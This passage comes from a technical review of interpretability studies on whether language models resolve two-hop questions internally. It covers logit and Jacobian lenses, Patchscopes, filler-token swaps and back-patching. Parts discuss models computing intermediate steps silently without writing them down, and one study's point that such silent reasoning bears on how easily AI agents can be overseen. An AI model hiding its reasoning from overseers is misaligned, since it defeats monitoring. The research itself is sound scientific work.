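Biran and colleagues' way of counting makes chance hits likely. A 32-layer model has 32 layers to read from and 32 to insert into, so three sampled texts for each pair make 3,072 texts per query. If each text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the bridge entity by accident, independently of the others, at least one text would name it in 26% of queries. For an 80-layer model, which gives 19,200 texts per query, the figure would be 85%.

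The texts are not independent, since neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so the true effect is smaller than this. Two other results suggest that chance does not explain most of the hits. Chance hits should be most common in LLaMA 3 70B, the deepest model, but both Pythia models have higher hit rates for both right and wrong answers. Also, when LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the hits clustered in two regions instead of spreading across all pairs of layers. One cluster came from hidden states in early layers, and the other from late hidden states inserted right at the end of the second run.

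Counting how often the same search finds a wrong name would provide a baseline. If it found Paul McCartney in 40% of the runs about "Imagine", finding John Lennon in 57% would mean much less. The table gives no such baseline for its percentages. Trained probes need a similar check, called a control task, in which researchers give the training examples arbitrary labels. If a probe learns those labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its ability to memorize and is little evidence of how the model organizes information.

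Even with a wrong-name baseline, a more specific problem would remain. The second prompt in Patchscopes has the model describe whatever the inserted hidden state represents. If the state represents only the song, the model could naturally write "Imagine is a song by John Lennon". A scorer who looks for Lennon's name could count this as a success, although the original run might never have identified the performer. To rule this out, researchers could repeat the reading on a prompt like "The length of Imagine is". If Lennon's name appeared just as often there, it would come with the song and would not be evidence of the first hop. Yang and colleagues' test with "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" is a check of this kind, and it suggests that the relation makes some difference, at least to the logit lens.

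Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that Patchscopes also gives the model extra computation. A hidden state from layer 20, inserted at layer 5 of the second run, passes through layers 6 to 20 again before the model writes anything. If the model failed the original question because it ran out of layers, the second run could use these repeated layers to work out "Yoko Ono" from a hidden state that contained only the information needed to derive it. This might explain why Patchscopes finds the correct answer in so many cases where the model gave a wrong one.

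Biran and colleagues regard Patchscopes' ability to extract information as an advantage because they think a model that can extract a name from a hidden state in a separate run can probably also do so while answering the question. But when the model answers wrongly, it may not have extracted the name, even if it could have.

### Two numbers and no sum

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) avoid the second problem in *Reading Between the Dots* by using the logit lens, which adds no layers. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt contained filler tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 50.

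The dots carry no information, but the model still computes hidden states for each one. Those hidden states can use information from the question, and later positions can use those hidden states. This lets the model do more work in parallel, for example by looking up one fact at one dot and another at the next. It does not lengthen the chain of steps as written reasoning does, because the dots are the same whatever the model computes and so cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as expected, because each position can only use what came earlier.

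| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number (age at which Mozart died, plus 93) | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts (atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon) | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter in a recalled name (last letter of the capital of Haryana) | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| A chain of equations with made-up variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

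The equations for Kimi K2 were somewhat easier. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

The most useful task here is adding two atomic numbers. The question names tungsten and carbon but doesn't give their atomic numbers, so the model has to recall 74 and 6 before it can add them. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every dot and every layer and checked which number scored highest. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number was clearest at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

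They also built a procedure that works without knowing the right numbers in advance. It takes the logit lens scores from the second half of the layers and subtracts each token's average over all questions, which removes tokens that score highly whatever the question. It then adds up the scores over all dots and layers and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, the judge, uses this list to predict which two numbers the original model was working with.

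With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the two best guesses were both correct for 82% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 90% of Kimi K2's. When Brauer and colleagues gave the judge a list from a different question, its success rate fell to almost zero, so the lists contain information specific to the question. The Patchscopes results lack this kind of baseline.

However, the judge infers some of the numbers itself. One list included the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "Np", "93" and "5", which point to neptunium and boron. A judge that knows chemistry can turn an element's name into its atomic number, even if the examined model only repeated the name from the question. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in each list with random ones, the judge still identified both correct numbers for 39% of DeepSeek V3's answers and 28% of Kimi K2's, down from 82% and 90%. They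 conclude that the judge mostly chooses among numbers already in the list. The drop supports this, but the judge's scores still overstate how often the model itself had recalled both numbers.

The stricter measure uses no judge. It counts how often both correct numbers are the two highest-scoring numbers in the list. Brauer and colleagues report it separately for right and wrong answers with ten dots of filler:

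| | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both addends in the top two | 34% | 55% | 72% | 82% |
| Correct sum in the top two | 22% | 2% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Correct sum in the top ten | 54% | 15% | 46% | 14% |

The two addends were easier to find when the model got the answer wrong. Brauer and colleagues' explanation is that when the model forms the correct sum, the sum often takes one of the top two places in the list and pushes out an addend.

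These are better examples of the upper right cell than the Patchscopes results because the numbers do not appear in the question, the logit lens adds no computation, and shuffled lists give almost no hits. In most of these failures, both models had recalled the two facts they needed. They also did so without filler dots, though less clearly. In 388 wrong answers that DeepSeek V3 gave without the dots, the addends were still somewhat readable, but the correct sum was absent.

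The missing sum is less informative than it looks, because the sum is also the final answer. If a model is about to write 81 instead of 80, we would expect 80 to be missing from its last layers whether the model failed to add at all or added 74 and 6 and got 81. Brauer and colleagues describe the failure as one of composition, but to separate these two cases one would also have to look for the model's wrong answer and check how close it was to the correct sum.

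Biran and colleagues found that Patchscopes decoded the correct final answer in 33% to 65% of recall failures. In the addition failures, the logit lens placed it in the top two in 2% or less. The models and tasks differ, and addition may fail in another way than recall. But the same gap would be expected if Patchscopes completes some of the second hops that the original run did not.

For some of the questions about capital cities that models got wrong in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, the model probably never retrieved the city. The right city was in the top two tokens for 58% of DeepSeek V3's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%.

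### Silent arithmetic through the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens for differences between layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers calculate for each layer ℓ

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The derivative inside the average is a matrix that describes how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t would change the final hidden state at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average runs over positions as well as texts. The readout of a hidden state h_ℓ is softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h_ℓ unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens.

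A derivative from one text mixes what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say with the effect it happens to have in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps mainly the general disposition. A word can therefore appear in the lens even if the model is not about to write it, as long as the hidden state would push the model towards that word in many other contexts.

The tuned lens also learns a correction for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Anthropic's researchers found that when a question has an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step, so it is poorly suited to finding intermediate results such as John Lennon.

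In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while mentally working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". Nothing the model wrote revealed the calculation.

A longer calculation shows the order of the steps more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. All three numbers rose through the lens rankings together at first, but they separated about 71% of the way through the layers. 21 was the first to reach the top rank, 42 reached it about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached it only in the last layers.

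Anthropic's researchers then tested whether models use such intermediate results. For 50 two-hop prompts like the one about the animal that spins webs, they replaced the intermediate concept with another of the same kind and checked whether the top answer changed to match. It did for 54% of the prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers ("8" for "6"). This suggests that the model represents the animal before it has worked out the number of legs. If the direction for "spider" already contained some "8", so that replacing it with the direction for "ant" directly inserted the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

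Another experiment compared the part of a concept's representation that the lens can read with the part it cannot. The researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over many prompts that implied it. The readable part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it alone changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

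This supports Belinkov's warning that trained probes may pick up features the network does not use. High probe accuracy would then show that the hidden state encodes John Lennon, but perhaps not in a form that helps the model find his spouse.

The strength of a concept in the lens also matters. In a further 192 trials, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in simple prompts such as "the capital of France is". At normal strength, the swap produced the intended answer 76 times. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been weakly present in the lens. Countries had the strongest presence and the most successful swaps, while number words had the weakest presence. Counting hits therefore treats a faint trace of Lennon the same as a strong one, although the strength seems to affect whether the model can use the concept.

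These experiments give the best evidence that models can work through intermediate steps without writing them down, but the models usually answer the tested prompts correctly. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts was close to perfect before any intervention. The experiments therefore show what successful reasoning looks like, but not how strongly Lennon would appear in a failed run.

The Jacobian lens also has limitations. In its basic form, it can identify only concepts that are a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3. For the sums of atomic numbers, it showed both addends and the sum most clearly at the same positions and layers as the logit lens did, with accuracies within 2 percentage points.

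### When the answer appears before the bridge

In the arithmetic example, the intermediate results appeared in the order a person would compute them. *Layer-Order Inversion* tests whether this holds for longer chains of facts. It applies Patchscopes to two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two, three or four hops from the MQuAKE dataset.

If a model works through the hops in order, it has to identify the first bridge entity before the final answer. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the average layers at which each first became decodable were:

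| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity, at the end of the source entity | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Final answer, at the end of the question | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared before the final answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity. In GPT-J, this did not happen on average, but at the last token of four-hop questions, the final answer appeared before any of the bridge entities.

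*Layer-Order Inversion* explains this with two kinds of recall. In one, successive layers at the same position retrieve one fact after another. In the other, which the paper compares to intuition, the wording of the whole question makes certain answers likely straight away. For example, a question that ends by asking for the capital of someone's country might make a few well-known capitals likely before the model has identified the person.

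The early answers could also be an artifact of Patchscopes. According to the paper, the texts Patchscopes generates from early layers are noisy and can name a relevant entity by accident. This especially affects an average of the earliest layers, because one accidental match in layer 1 counts as the first appearance. But filtering out suspicious texts did not remove the effect for four-hop questions in Llama 3, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

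Biran and colleagues' results show a milder version of the same pattern. At the last token of LLaMA 3 70B's correct two-hop answers, the final answer first appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the bridge entity at layer 35.2. The bridge entity had already appeared at the source entity by layer 27.1, so the hops may still have happened in order. But reading only the last token would have suggested the reverse order.

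If an answer can appear before the facts it depends on, its presence does not prove that the model derived it. This may help explain the last column of Biran and colleagues' table. "Yoko Ono" might be decodable in a failed run because the question loosely suggests her, along with several other candidates, rather than because the model completed both hops and then discarded the result.

*Layer-Order Inversion* also examines failures where the model had learned each individual fact. In these failures, entities from later hops were harder to decode than in successful runs, particularly from early layers at the end of the question. Even in deep layers, the correct answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities. The paper therefore proposes that failures occur either because the model recalls too little about the later hops or because its later attention layers fail to pick out the relevant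 part of what it has recalled.

The weaker recall in *Layer-Order Inversion* is mainly in later hops, so it is largely consistent with Biran and colleagues, who found bridge entities about as often behind wrong answers as behind right ones. The two studies also agree on later hops. For LLaMA 3 8B, which both tested, Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity in 46% of cases whether the answer was right or wrong, but they decoded the final answer in 74% of cases when the model was right and 40% when it was wrong. A model can therefore succeed at the first hop and still recall too little for the second.

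### Little information at the end of the prompt

A patching experiment by Yu and colleagues appears to go further. They report that the hidden states at the end of the prompt held almost no information. From this and the gains from longer written reasoning, they conclude that the problem arises while the model generates its answer.

This need not conflict with the other findings, because the task is different. Yu and colleagues ask about the order of historical events. If a model can write down the dates before it answers, it doesn't need to have them ready, let alone compared, by the end of the prompt. In the Lennon question, by contrast, the next token has to begin the answer, so any intermediate result the model will use must already exist.

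Patching can also give a negative result when the information is spread over several positions. In the sums of atomic numbers, each addend was clearest at a different group of dots. In the Lennon question, Patchscopes found the bridge entity more often at "Imagine" than at the final "is" in most models. Reading only the end of the prompt would have missed many of these intermediate results.

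## Changing hidden states to see whether the answer can be rescued

Finding a representation of John Lennon in the hidden states of a failed run doesn't show that it affected the answer. To test whether an intermediate result has an effect, researchers can remove it and check whether the right answer becomes less likely. They can also move, strengthen or supply the intermediate result in a failed run and check whether the model now gives the right answer.

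Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of removing the bridge entity. They calculated the logit lens scores at the last token of a two-hop question and lowered those of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary. They then solved for the hidden state that would produce the altered scores and substituted it for the original. In LLaMA 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B, doing this at layers 15 to 20 made the right final answer less likely. Removing randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect, so the models apparently do use what the lens shows there. But the result is an average over all the questions, so it doesn't show whether a trace of Lennon in a failed run affects the answer.

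### Swapping the dots between questions

The filler-token experiments of Brauer and colleagues allow a more precise test. For every token, including a dot, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which attention uses at later positions. Brauer and colleagues paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another person's age at death plus 93. They then reran one question (the target), keeping its wording but replacing the keys and values of its dots with those from the other question (the donor).

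The swap changed the model's predictions, which it would not have done if the dots were mere padding. In 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong.

Brauer and colleagues repeated the test with 409 pairs of equation chains that share the same arithmetic but differ in one hidden value. The swap raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, but to the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most of the other changes disrupted the target's answer without producing the donor's.

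A likely reason is that the target's question is still in the prompt. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 attends to the question most at one particular layer. At that layer, it still gives the question 3% to 4% of its attention when dots are added, and it gives about 18% to the dots when there are 100 of them. After a swap, the model therefore has access to both the target's numbers and the donor's, and a mixture of the two calculations will usually match neither result. The donor's dots may also carry a wrong value, because the models get many of these equations wrong even with filler.

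Brauer and colleagues compared these swaps with the logit lens readings on sums of two atomic numbers, using 405 pairs that differ only in the first number. Swapping all the filler moved the donor's answer up by 70 ranks. Swapping only the 12 positions where the lens had most often found the first number moved it up by 65, while swapping the other 41 moved it up by 12 and never produced the donor's answer. In this task at least, the model uses a number from the same positions where the lens can read it.

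These swaps use numbers from a different question, so they can't show whether a failed run already contained enough information to reach the right answer. Back-patching was an attempt to test that.

### Back-patching step by step

Biran and colleagues use only material from the failed run itself:

1. They run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state of one token at a later layer, such as layer 20.
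2. They run the same prompt again. At an earlier layer, such as layer 8, they replace the hidden state of the same token with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish and the model write its answer, always taking the most probable next token.

In this example, layers 9 to 20 process the material a second time. Nobody tells the model who performed "Imagine".

Biran and colleagues applied this to the questions that each model had got wrong despite knowing both facts. They tried two tokens separately. The table gives the share of failures for which back-patching produced the right answer:

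| Model | At the end of the source entity ("Imagine") | At the end of the prompt ("is") |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

This fits the paper's explanation that the model identifies the bridge entity too late, when too few layers remain to complete the second hop. Early layers usually resolve the first hop, so they must hold facts about people. Moving the hidden state for Lennon down to layer 8 may therefore allow these layers to supply Yoko Ono.

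Some of their other measurements support this. They estimated when information from "Imagine" reaches the end of the prompt, partly by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the information moved at about layer 10, just after the bridge entity became decodable. When it answered wrongly, the information moved at about layer 7, about four layers before the bridge entity became decodable, so it seems to have moved before the model had computed the bridge entity. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversal, but the other three models do not. The comparison is also uneven, because blocking had to make a right answer wrong to count, whereas any change in the text counted for a wrong answer. This looser test may have been met at earlier layers.

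At the end of the prompt in LLaMA 2 13B, most successful back-patches copied an upper layer into a lower one, as the explanation predicts. At "Imagine", successes came more often from copying one low layer into another. Biran and colleagues suggest that this gives the model a better chance at the first hop. If so, in some of the rescued cases the model may not have identified Lennon until back-patching helped it do so. One could measure how common this is by comparing the rescue rate for failures where Patchscopes had found the bridge entity with the rate for failures where it had not.

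### 496 attempts per question

A failure counts as rescued if any pair of layers gives the right answer, so some rescues may happen by chance, as with the Patchscopes readings. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 ÷ 2 = 496 pairs in which the first layer comes after the second, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 independent attempts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer by accident, 39% of failures would count as rescued.

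The attempts are not really independent, and the rescue rate doesn't simply rise with their number. Pythia 6.9B has 496 pairs and a higher rate than LLaMA 3 70B, which has 3,160. Accidental rescues are still plausible, because the model can recall both facts and may already rank the right answer near the top, so almost any disturbance could push it into first place. Successes cluster in certain layers, but that is only weak evidence against accidental rescues, since a disturbance also has more effect in some layers than in others.

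Biran and colleagues report that back-patching also kept 100% of right answers right. By the same criterion, a question counts toward this figure if back-patching between at least one pair of layers leaves its answer right. Copying a state between neighboring layers will often be harmless, so we can learn little from the figure about how much damage a typical back-patch does.

One useful control would be to back-patch questions for which the model lacks the second fact. If a model can't correctly answer who John Lennon's spouse was, but patching between some pair of layers still yields "Yoko Ono", that is luck or a shortcut. The rescue rate on such questions would give a baseline, though probably one that is too low, because a model that lacks the fact is also less likely to produce the right answer by accident. Researchers could therefore also insert an unrelated hidden state of the same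 size, to measure how often disturbance alone corrects the answer. They could also choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and test it on another, so that picking the best pair after seeing the results doesn't inflate the rescue rate.

A related experiment shows that disturbance alone can achieve quite a lot. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes hidden states from a run in which the model reasons in writing and inserts them at the end of a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. For patches that had led to a right answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, the experimenters replaced the inserted state with others of the same length that pointed in increasingly different directions:

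| Similarity to the original direction (cosine) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still gave the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

Most patches stopped working when the direction was random, so the content of the hidden state clearly matters. But about a fifth still worked. Some of these may be questions the model answers correctly without a patch. In the rest, random noise would have corrected the answer, and back-patching has up to 496 chances to produce such a correction.

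### A replication with a control

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) tested back-patching again, this time with questions about weekdays. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, correctly answered 96% of questions that asked for one shift, such as two days after Monday, but only 36% of those that required two shifts in a row. Random guessing would get 14% right.

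Serval tried 78 pairs of layers at the end of the prompt and then retested the two best. As a control, he inserted the hidden state from another question with a different answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was with the question's own state than with the control:

| | Layer 16 into layer 13 | Layer 19 into layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions (used to choose the pairs) | +7.7 | +1.4 |
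| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 | −1.0 |

Serval concludes that effects of this size do not reliably show where the model computes the second hop, because the best pair changes from run to run. That seems right for the second pair. But the first pair beat the control every time, including on the new questions, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 12.1 points, so it may have a small but real effect.

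Even so, back-patching may not be rescuing answers. The control state comes from a question with a different answer, so it could push the model towards that answer and lower its score. Back-patching would then score higher than the control only because it does less harm. Comparing it with unpatched runs of the same questions would settle this, but Serval's table doesn't include them. Weekday arithmetic may also fail for different reasons than the recall of facts about people. The replication does show that with a fixed pair of layers and a control, the advantage shrinks to a few points, far below the 32% to 66% that Biran and colleagues found by searching all pairs.

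Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet practical for answering questions, because only some layer pairs work and nobody knows in advance which. *Auto-Patching* (2025) addresses this by training a classifier to choose which hidden states to patch in LLaMA 2. It reports better performance on two-hop questions from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. This improvement is more convincing than one found by searching over all pairs, because the classifier chooses before anyone checks the answer.

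### More computation or missing content

If a fixed back-patch reliably turned failures into right answers, that would suggest that the failed run already contained the information it needed and lacked only enough layers to finish the computation. Other repairs produce right answers by giving the model the missing content, so their success is much weaker evidence about what the failed run contained.

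Memory injection is the clearest example. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". They then added the name "The Great Barrier Reef" directly to the model's internal computation:

a → a + τ · B · W_Uᵀ

Here a is the output of attention at one layer, B marks the tokens of the name, W_Uᵀ maps them to a vector in the model's hidden space, and τ sets the strength. In this example, the probability of "Australia" rose by 189%.

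Sakarvadia and colleagues tried injections at every layer, with strengths from 1 to 15. At the best combination, the average probability of the right answer rose by 45% and 68% in two sizes of GPT-2 on 106 handwritten prompts, and by 424% and 204% on 1,000 automatically generated ones. Injecting common words instead mostly lowered that probability. Random words raised it in the larger model on the generated prompts, but by at most 18%.

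The 424% increase is small in absolute terms. The smaller model initially gave the right answers to the generated prompts an average probability of 0.086%, which a 424% increase would raise to only about 0.45%. The probability was no higher when the prompt named the bridge entity outright (0.07%), so the model probably hadn't learned most of these facts. Even on the handwritten prompts, where the model had learned more, the injection shows only that GPT-2 can make some use of a name that researchers supply.

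Li and colleagues run the model on a two-hop question, such as one asking for the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. They also run it on the second hop alone, which names the creator, Edgar Allan Poe. By swapping single components between the two runs, they find that attention at the last token in layers 18 and 19 has the largest effect on the right answer. To repair the model, they edit the weights there so that the input from the two-hop question produces the output from the second-hop question, while changing the response to other inputs as little as possible.

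Before the edit, LLaMA 2 7B answered "France". After it, the model answered "United States", even when Li and colleagues reworded the question. When they asked in which city Dupin's creator died, the edit changed the answer from Paris to Baltimore. This suggests that the edit added information about Poe rather than just the answer "United States". But that information came from a prompt containing Poe's name, and whoever wrote the prompt had to know already that Poe created Dupin.

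Li and colleagues also compared their edit with two alternatives. One was memory injection. The other reroutes the model's own hidden state for the first hop to the place where the second hop needs it, a method from Ghandeharioun and colleagues. The measure is how often the right answer became more probable than the wrong answer the model had originally given:

| | LLaMA 2 7B | OpenAlpaca 3B |
|---|---|---|
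| No repair | 59.5% | 58.0% |
| Rerouting the model's own state | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Memory injection | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Editing with the second-hop question | 87.5% | 95.3% |

The measure averages the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so it doesn't match what the model writes. By this measure, the right answer was already ahead in more than half of the failures before any repair. The comparison is still suggestive, because rerouting the model's own material didn't help, while importing material from an easier question helped a lot. Perhaps the model's own state often lacked a usable version of the bridge entity, or Li and colleagues may not have found the best layers for rerouting, which was a rival to their method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that rerouting worked best into layers 6 to 16 of Vicuna 13B and failed in late layers, but they had only 46 questions for which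 the model knew both facts.

In the extreme case, a patch supplies the answer itself, and the model only has to pass it on. Serval took the hidden state from a one-shift question whose answer was the same weekday and inserted it into a two-shift question. Inserting it at layer 28 or later raised accuracy from 32% to about 95%.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also transfers hidden states from written reasoning to direct runs, and reports that a state can recover the right answer even when the written reasoning ended in a wrong one. This is evidence about written reasoning but not about the direct run, which never took those extra steps.

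### A trained link from late layers to early ones

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) introduces a more systematic version of back-patching. After a normal pass, an added attention component lets an early layer attend to the hidden states of all higher layers, and the model runs again with the retrieved information. The component learns what to retrieve during training, so nobody has to search for a pair of layers.

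With this link at layer 6, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset rose from 11.5% to 47.8%. Three other models improved by 31 to 34 percentage points. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the component copied mainly from layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother" into layer 6 at the end of the prompt. This would be expected if the model had identified Mozart's mother too late.

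But training on two-hop questions might improve accuracy even without a backward link, for example by teaching the model not to stop at the bridge entity. A good control would be to train an equally large component that can't read later layers. In a separate test on sums of three numbers, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou moved the link to different layers of an older Llama model. Accuracy was 67.1% without the link and peaked at 93.2% with the link at layer 6, then declined steadily as they moved it higher. A higher link gives the model fewer layers to repeat, so the extra computation probably accounts for part of the gain, at least in arithmetic.

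### Too late, too faint or outcompeted

Late resolution is one of three main explanations for why a model that has learned both facts gives the wrong answer. Another is weak recall, in which a fact that the model recalls easily in a short question may be recalled much more weakly in a longer one. The third is weak extraction, in which the right answer is present but the last layers do not select it. *Layer-Order Inversion* combines weak recall and weak extraction.

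Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou examined how extraction can fail, using 568 questions in which all the entities are people. They compared the right answer with two likely mistakes. LLaMA 2 7B ranked the right answer highest in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity highest in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it preferred the answer reached by skipping the first hop, such as Mozart's own spouse instead of the bridge entity's spouse.

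A model processes text from left to right, so its hidden states at "mother" are the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The late layers there favor "Maria" as the next word. When the end of the prompt draws on these states at around layer 28, the last few layers raise the score of Leopold, her husband, but they raise Maria's more. As in late resolution, the second hop starts late. But in this account the last layers do have the second fact, and the model still answers wrongly because the bridge entity, Maria, outscores Leopold.

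Different failures may well have different causes. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 7B stopped at the bridge entity in 36% of a sample of 200 two-hop questions, which fits this kind of competition. They also used the logit lens on individual examples. The bridge entity never appeared in one, appeared more faintly than in the second-hop question in another, and appeared only in the last layer in a third.

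Back-patching can't tell the three explanations apart, because it could work under all of them. It gives late information more layers, but it also lets the early layers recall a faint fact again, which is how *Layer-Order Inversion* interprets it. And it gives the model another chance to select the right answer. A better test would apply a different change for each explanation to the same failed questions:

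| Explanation | What goes wrong | Change that should rescue the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Late resolution | Lennon appears after the layers that know his spouse | Move Lennon to an earlier layer without making him stronger |
| Weak recall | Lennon or Ono is too faint in the longer question | Strengthen what is there, at the same layer |
| Weak extraction | Ono is present, but another name wins | Weaken the winning name in the last layers |

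Researchers would need to choose the layers and strengths using other questions, and compare each change with the same change for a wrong name, such as Paul McCartney. If strengthening the representation of Lennon in place worked as well as moving it, there would be little reason to attribute the failure to the number of layers. If removing it from the last layers were enough to produce "Yoko Ono", the model must have completed the second hop but failed to select the answer. Strengthening the representation of Ono would be less informative, because it gives the model the answer.

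Researchers could also test late resolution on successful runs. They could remove the representation of Lennon from the early layers of a run that ends in "Yoko Ono" and restore it, at its original strength, several layers later. If the model then answered incorrectly, and did so more often the later they restored it, that would be direct evidence that timing matters. This test would also avoid the main weakness of back-patching, because a disturbance is much less likely to produce such a pattern by luck than to produce one right answer in 496 attempts.

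## Training models from known facts to find the cause

When an existing model fails to answer "Yoko Ono", it may have learned to chain such facts but made a mistake this time, or it may never have learned to chain them. Its training data could help show which, but few developers publish theirs. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on invented facts. They then know which facts the model was trained on and whether the training data ever combined them. If it didn't, a right answer can't come from a memorized link between the first and last entity.

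### Invented couples

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on these facts, with every question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included a two-hop question that requires both facts, such as in which city Russ's spouse was born. These questions appeared both with and without written reasoning, to teach the models how to answer them. For the other 243 pairs, the models were trained only on the separate facts and then tested on the two-hop question.

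All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write down the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from another question.

Late resolution can't fully explain such a complete failure. If layer order were the only obstacle and models stored facts at random depths, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only higher layers on the second ones. Accuracy without written reasoning still didn't recover. The test was imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling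 single facts.

Another experiment added a training penalty for when the logit lens did not show the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to represent the entity there for the training questions but not for new ones. So we can't tell from this experiment what would have happened if the model had resolved the first hop in time.

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly when both facts about a couple were in the same training document or in the prompt. But a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model take a shortcut by linking them directly. With the facts in the prompt, the model still has to connect them, but it can find both with attention and doesn't have to recall either from its weights.

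A revised version of the paper added a more informative condition, in which only the first fact is invented. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the fact that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created that person's favorite language. The model recalled about 65% of the real second facts and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. No text had linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so a memorized association can't explain these answers.

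The conclusion changed accordingly. In the first version, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general capability for silent multi-hop reasoning, and suggested that this could make AI agents easier to oversee because they would have to plan in writing. In the revised version, they stated that models are undeniably capable of such reasoning. They also warned that invented facts can make models look less capable than they are, while real facts can make them look more capable by allowing shortcuts. The softer conclusion is right, because failures on one kind of fact can't establish a general inability and the 20% result is evidence against one.

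### A hundred thousand invented people

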